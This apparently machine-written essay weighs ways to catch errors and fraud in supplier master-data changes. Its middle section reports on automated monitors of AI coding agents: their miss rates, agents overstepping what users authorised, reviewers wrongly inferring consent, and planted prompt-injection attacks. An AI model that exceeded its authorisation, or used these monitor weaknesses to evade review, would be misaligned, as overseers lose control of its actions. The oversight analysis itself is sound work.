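Garza and colleagues also report that when staff had to read through patients' medical records and work out what to enter, 6.57% of fields were wrong, more than 20 times the rate for typing from a form. An agent that reads a web page and wrongly concludes that a case holds one bottle is making this kind of mistake. To catch it, the second person has to check the case or the manufacturer's packing data, not just retype a figure from the page.

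Hiding the number adds little time to a bank account change, because the telephone call takes ten minutes with or without double entry. Mismatches create more work. According to *Human resource requirements for quality-assured electronic data capture*, two versions of a tuberculosis register disagreed in 6% of records in Cambodia and 39% in Viet Nam. Those records had many fields, so the share would be lower for a single case quantity, but at 39%, 4,000 records would produce 1,560 disagreements to settle.

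Some researchers think double entry adds too little accuracy to justify doubling the time and cost. For this reason, the trials unit described in *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* uses single entry with automatic checks. That seems right for most of the wholesaler's product file, where typing everything twice might prevent only six errors. It's a poor reason to skip double entry for bank accounts, where one wrong value can cost €60,000.

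### Planting errors to measure the approver

Airport screeners, like approvers, almost never see what they are looking for. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's belongings. The software records how many of these images each screener catches. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

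A company could do the same with seeded test changes, such as a request to change a supplier's account number to a false one. If the approver confirms it, the program that writes to the supplier file matches the request to a list she can't see, discards it and records a miss. If she phones the supplier, somebody there has to know about the test, so the company needs a few suppliers to agree to take part. Approvers would also get individual feedback from the results, which kept people checking in Cymek's experiments.

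The tests have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate the realism of 600 X-ray images with projected threats. They judged 34% unrealistic, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay on top of a small purse. Screeners at the airport had caught 88% of the projected threats, but they would probably catch fewer real ones. Still, screeners who do well on projected images also tend to do well on a separate certification test, so the scores are useful for comparing screeners.

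A test of approvals for supplier file changes works better if it copies a real fraud, including the polite email and the plausible reason for changing banks. Approvers would probably recognize a request from "Test Supplier Ltd" to pay account 12345678 as a test.

Small tests give only a rough estimate of how often an approver catches bad changes. Suppose an approver catches 14 of 20 seeded changes, or 70%. The 95% interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so she might miss more than half of such changes or only one in eight. If she catches 17 of 20 after some training, the improvement could easily be luck. Even if she catches all 20, her true miss rate could still be as high as one in six.

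With 140 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%. But at ten minutes per call, 200 tests take 33 hours of approvers' time, and at two tests a week they take almost two years. A company with five approvers can get a usable figure sooner by pooling their results, but that figure describes the team rather than any one person.

Tests also need to count false alarms. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, planted errors in 5 of 20 automatically produced radiotherapy plans and asked five hospital physicists to review them. Each altered plan had either the wrong dose or the wrong margin, which is the strip of tissue around the target that also receives radiation. Four physicists caught the wrong dose in the first ten plans and three did in the second ten. None of the five flagged a correct dose as wrong.

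The physicists did much worse at checking the margins. Two never checked them. The other three caught every wrong margin, but they also flagged 37%, 69% and 87% of the correct ones. Labelling the wrong margins as non-standard didn't help, perhaps because nobody expected to find that information in a label.

Reviewers could check the dose by comparing a number with a written instruction, while checking the margin required fiddly measurements in three dimensions. The study was small, but it suggests that a company should measure approvers' accuracy separately for each sensitive field. An approver who is good at comparing a case quantity with a packing sheet may be poor at judging whether two supplier records describe the same firm.

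Tests with planted errors can also show that a reviewer notices errors but approves them anyway. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, four of five radiation therapists caught every planted error in a set of scans. The fifth pointed out all the errors aloud, but got distracted and approved every scan. A quieter room might help that therapist more than further training in spotting errors.

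*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws across all of an AI agent's activity and counting those that neither software nor people catch. To test changes to supplier records, the company would send a forged email to the agent's mailbox. This tests the whole process, including any requests that wrongly skip approval, although an uncaught flaw doesn't show which part failed.

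Approval rates and decision times are easy to collect, but neither measures how many errors get through. Decision time is slightly more informative than approval rate. Angosta, Ebmeyer and colleagues (2016), in *Full speed ahead*, timed 154 students checking data sheets and found a weak correlation between time and accuracy (r = 0.14, not statistically significant). At that correlation, time would account for about 2% of the variation in accuracy. But many students scored perfectly, which makes any relationship harder to see, and the least accurate students spent very little time.

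Decision time works best as a minimum threshold. An approver who confirms a new bank account eight seconds after opening the request almost certainly didn't call the supplier, but one who takes 15 minutes may have called or may have been doing something else.

### Letting software review most requests

An automated reviewer could leave approvers with fewer requests and more time for each. The best-documented example is in Claude Code. Some actions skip its review, such as reading files or editing them inside the user's project, where the user can inspect and undo the edits. For all other actions, an AI model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read.

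The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, the model looks again at the same information and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the quick check, so the slower one rarely runs.

In March 2026 Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Good actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
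|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an agent's attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000, but lets through about five more of the 52 overeager actions. The measured miss rate is 17%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude actions that nobody noticed.

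In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. This could easily happen with supplier records. If an accountant tells an agent to "process this week's supplier emails", an automated reviewer may take that as permission to change a supplier's bank account.

As an illustration, if the same rates applied to 1,000 changes to master data, 10 of them bad, the full system would stop about 4 good changes and 8 bad ones. An approver who checked only those 12 would have time to check them properly. Most of the requests she saw would also be bad, and in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment people missed far fewer targets when targets were common. However, two bad changes would go through unseen. Turan's model also supports sending only some actions to a person, but for changes to bank accounts the company can feasibly send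 them all.

Anthropic has since improved the reviewer by giving the model more background, such as whether a code repository was public. Its miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% on invented attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had inserted into records of real coding work. Background could also help with reviewing master data. For example, a new bank account for a supplier in April is more suspicious if the supplier's phone number changed in March.

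Another evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, has limited relevance here. Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that the agents read. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the automated reviewer on, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the reviewer had few successful attacks to prevent. A forged email is also a different kind of attack. It doesn't have to divert the agent from its task, because the agent's job is to update suppliers' bank details.

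Different models could check each other's work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The systems evidently didn't all miss the same errors, which is encouraging for a company that uses two different models. But Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also add up when several systems review the same paper. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. A reviewer of a change request might likewise not notice that something is missing, such as a record of a call to the supplier.

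A model with access to the right source may not consult it. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed figures from company accounts and could look up each one in the original statement. It nearly always looked up either everything or nothing, depending on what its instructions said checking and errors would cost. Whenever a lookup exposed a wrong figure, the model corrected it. The software should therefore require the lookup for sensitive fields rather than leave it to the model's judgement.

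Anthropic has also compared automated and manual review in ordinary use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Anthropic reports that the rate was lower with automated review at every level of severity it tested.

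These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the lower percentage may not mean less harm overall. Suppose manual and automated review each cover 100,000 sessions. If the safety systems flag 1,000 of the manual sessions, 63 contain serious harm. If they flag 3,000 of the automated sessions, perhaps because those run longer, 72 do. Automated review would then have the lower percentage but slightly more sessions with serious harm. Anthropic's article doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out.

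Users also chose how to work, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the tasks they gave the agent. Still, the result is in the same direction as that of Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. Together they are fair evidence that automated review works better than the way most people click through prompts in a coding tool.

The tests don't show that automated review beats a careful approver who calls the supplier. A new bank account is the kind of high-stakes change that Anthropic still advises people to review themselves. Automated review would suit a low-stakes change well, such as a corrected postcode.

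### Keeping the approver alert and skilled

Some researchers want companies to do more for the people who remain in the process. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising an agent erodes the abilities needed to supervise it. Agents will make mistakes that testing before release can't foresee, so someone has to watch them work. But the better the agent is, the less often that person has to step in, and the more they lose their skill and their awareness of what is going on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

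They also describe a possible vicious circle in which tired users reward confident, easily skimmed explanations with approval, and agents trained on those approvals produce more of them. A company could reduce this risk by keeping routine approvals out of the training data, or by using only those that someone has audited.

Their remedies include planting known errors and asking people to record their own answer before they see the agent's, which is similar to double data entry. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and an end to targets that reward speed. They warn that monitoring approvers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that any measure can lose its value once people are judged by it. For example, an approver whose bonus depends on catching planted errors may learn to recognize those without getting better at catching real ones.

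Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, including the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The reply is reasonable, but some of their evidence for mental decline is only distantly related to approving records. It includes users' own accounts and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI.

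Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who say that clearer explanations and better screens will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can be wrong and that no screen eliminates fatigue. An experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) supports their caution. It tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that judges a new approval screen by asking approvers whether they like it could therefore adopt one that speeds up review without reducing mistakes.

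A well-aligned AI agent, meaning one that reliably does what people want, can still mistake a forged email for a real one, so its changes to master data would still need human supervision. Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that well-aligned AI will make supervision unnecessary. They argue that nobody has shown this, and that users' ratings are a poor guide to whether an agent deserves trust.

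Their paper presents an argument and a list of proposals but doesn't test them, and the evidence for individual remedies is uneven. Varying the appearance of warnings has some of the best support. In the three-week phone experiment by Vance and colleagues, people whose warnings changed in appearance kept heeding them for longer than people who saw the same design every time. An approval screen could vary what it emphasises, and show a large alert only when, for example, the supplier's contact details have also changed recently. It should keep the account number in the same place, because moving it makes misreading more likely.

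Workload limits are mostly a matter of arithmetic. Sixty ten-minute calls take ten hours, and training can't fit them into one approver's day. Rotation gives approvers a rest and makes collusion harder, but it can also assign a change to a cleaning fluid's record to someone who has never handled the product.

Practice without automation makes more sense for the case quantity than for the bank account, since calling a supplier to check an account takes little skill. A warehouse manager could enter the case quantities for 20 new products a month straight from the boxes, without seeing the agent's figures. This might take an hour or two and would keep up her knowledge of the stock. Comparing her figures with the agent's would also give the company a small independent check.

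### Checking facts, waiting and undoing

Some changes may not need prior human approval if software can compare the new value with an outside fact. Even crude automatic checks help direct reviewers' attention. In *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact*, electronic checks on respondents' ages found 11 real mistakes in 416 questionnaires, while random manual checks found 1 in 800. A similar filter on age at marriage produced many false alarms, so the choice of rule matters.

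The case quantity suits this method well because the manufacturer publishes packing data and a warehouse can weigh a case. If a full bottle weighs a kilogram and the case weighs a little over 12 kilograms, a case quantity of one is wrong. Software could accept changes that agree with both sources and send the rest to someone who knows the product.

Software can check whether many bank account numbers are valid, because they contain check digits calculated from the other digits. This catches most typing errors but not fraud, because a thief's account number is also valid. Comparing the supplier's name with the name on the account is a much better check, and the receiving bank in Baltimore noticed a mismatch of this kind. A thief may still open an account under a similar name, so the comparison should come before the telephone call, not replace it.

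Delayed activation means that an approved change takes effect only after a set time. It helps only if somebody is likely to discover the error during the wait. If the company approves the forged request on Monday but waits seven days before using the new account, the first Friday's €20,000 goes to the real supplier. If nobody discovers the forgery in that time, the thief receives the next three payments instead of the first three, and the company still loses €60,000.

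The delay becomes useful if the company also notifies the supplier, using contact details it held before the request arrived. The supplier then has a week to object. The company should telephone or write by post as well as email, in case the thief controls the supplier's mailbox. However, suppliers that really have changed banks may have to wait an extra week for their money if the old account has closed.

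One night is probably enough for the case quantity. The ordering software could calculate the next day's orders with both the old and the new value before anyone uses the new one. An order for 550 cases of cleaning fluid where there had been none would stand out, even to someone who didn't know the product.

Reversal goes further and lets the change take effect without approval, assuming somebody can undo it. Claude Code doesn't review edits inside a user's project for this reason. Reversal works for a product description because restoring the old text repairs nearly all the damage. It can work for a case quantity if the company also puts large purchase orders and deliveries on hold when they depend on a recently changed value. The company then only has to restore the quantity to 12 and cancel the held order, but the holds briefly delay some genuine orders.

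It doesn't work for the bank account, because restoring the old number doesn't bring back money that has already gone.
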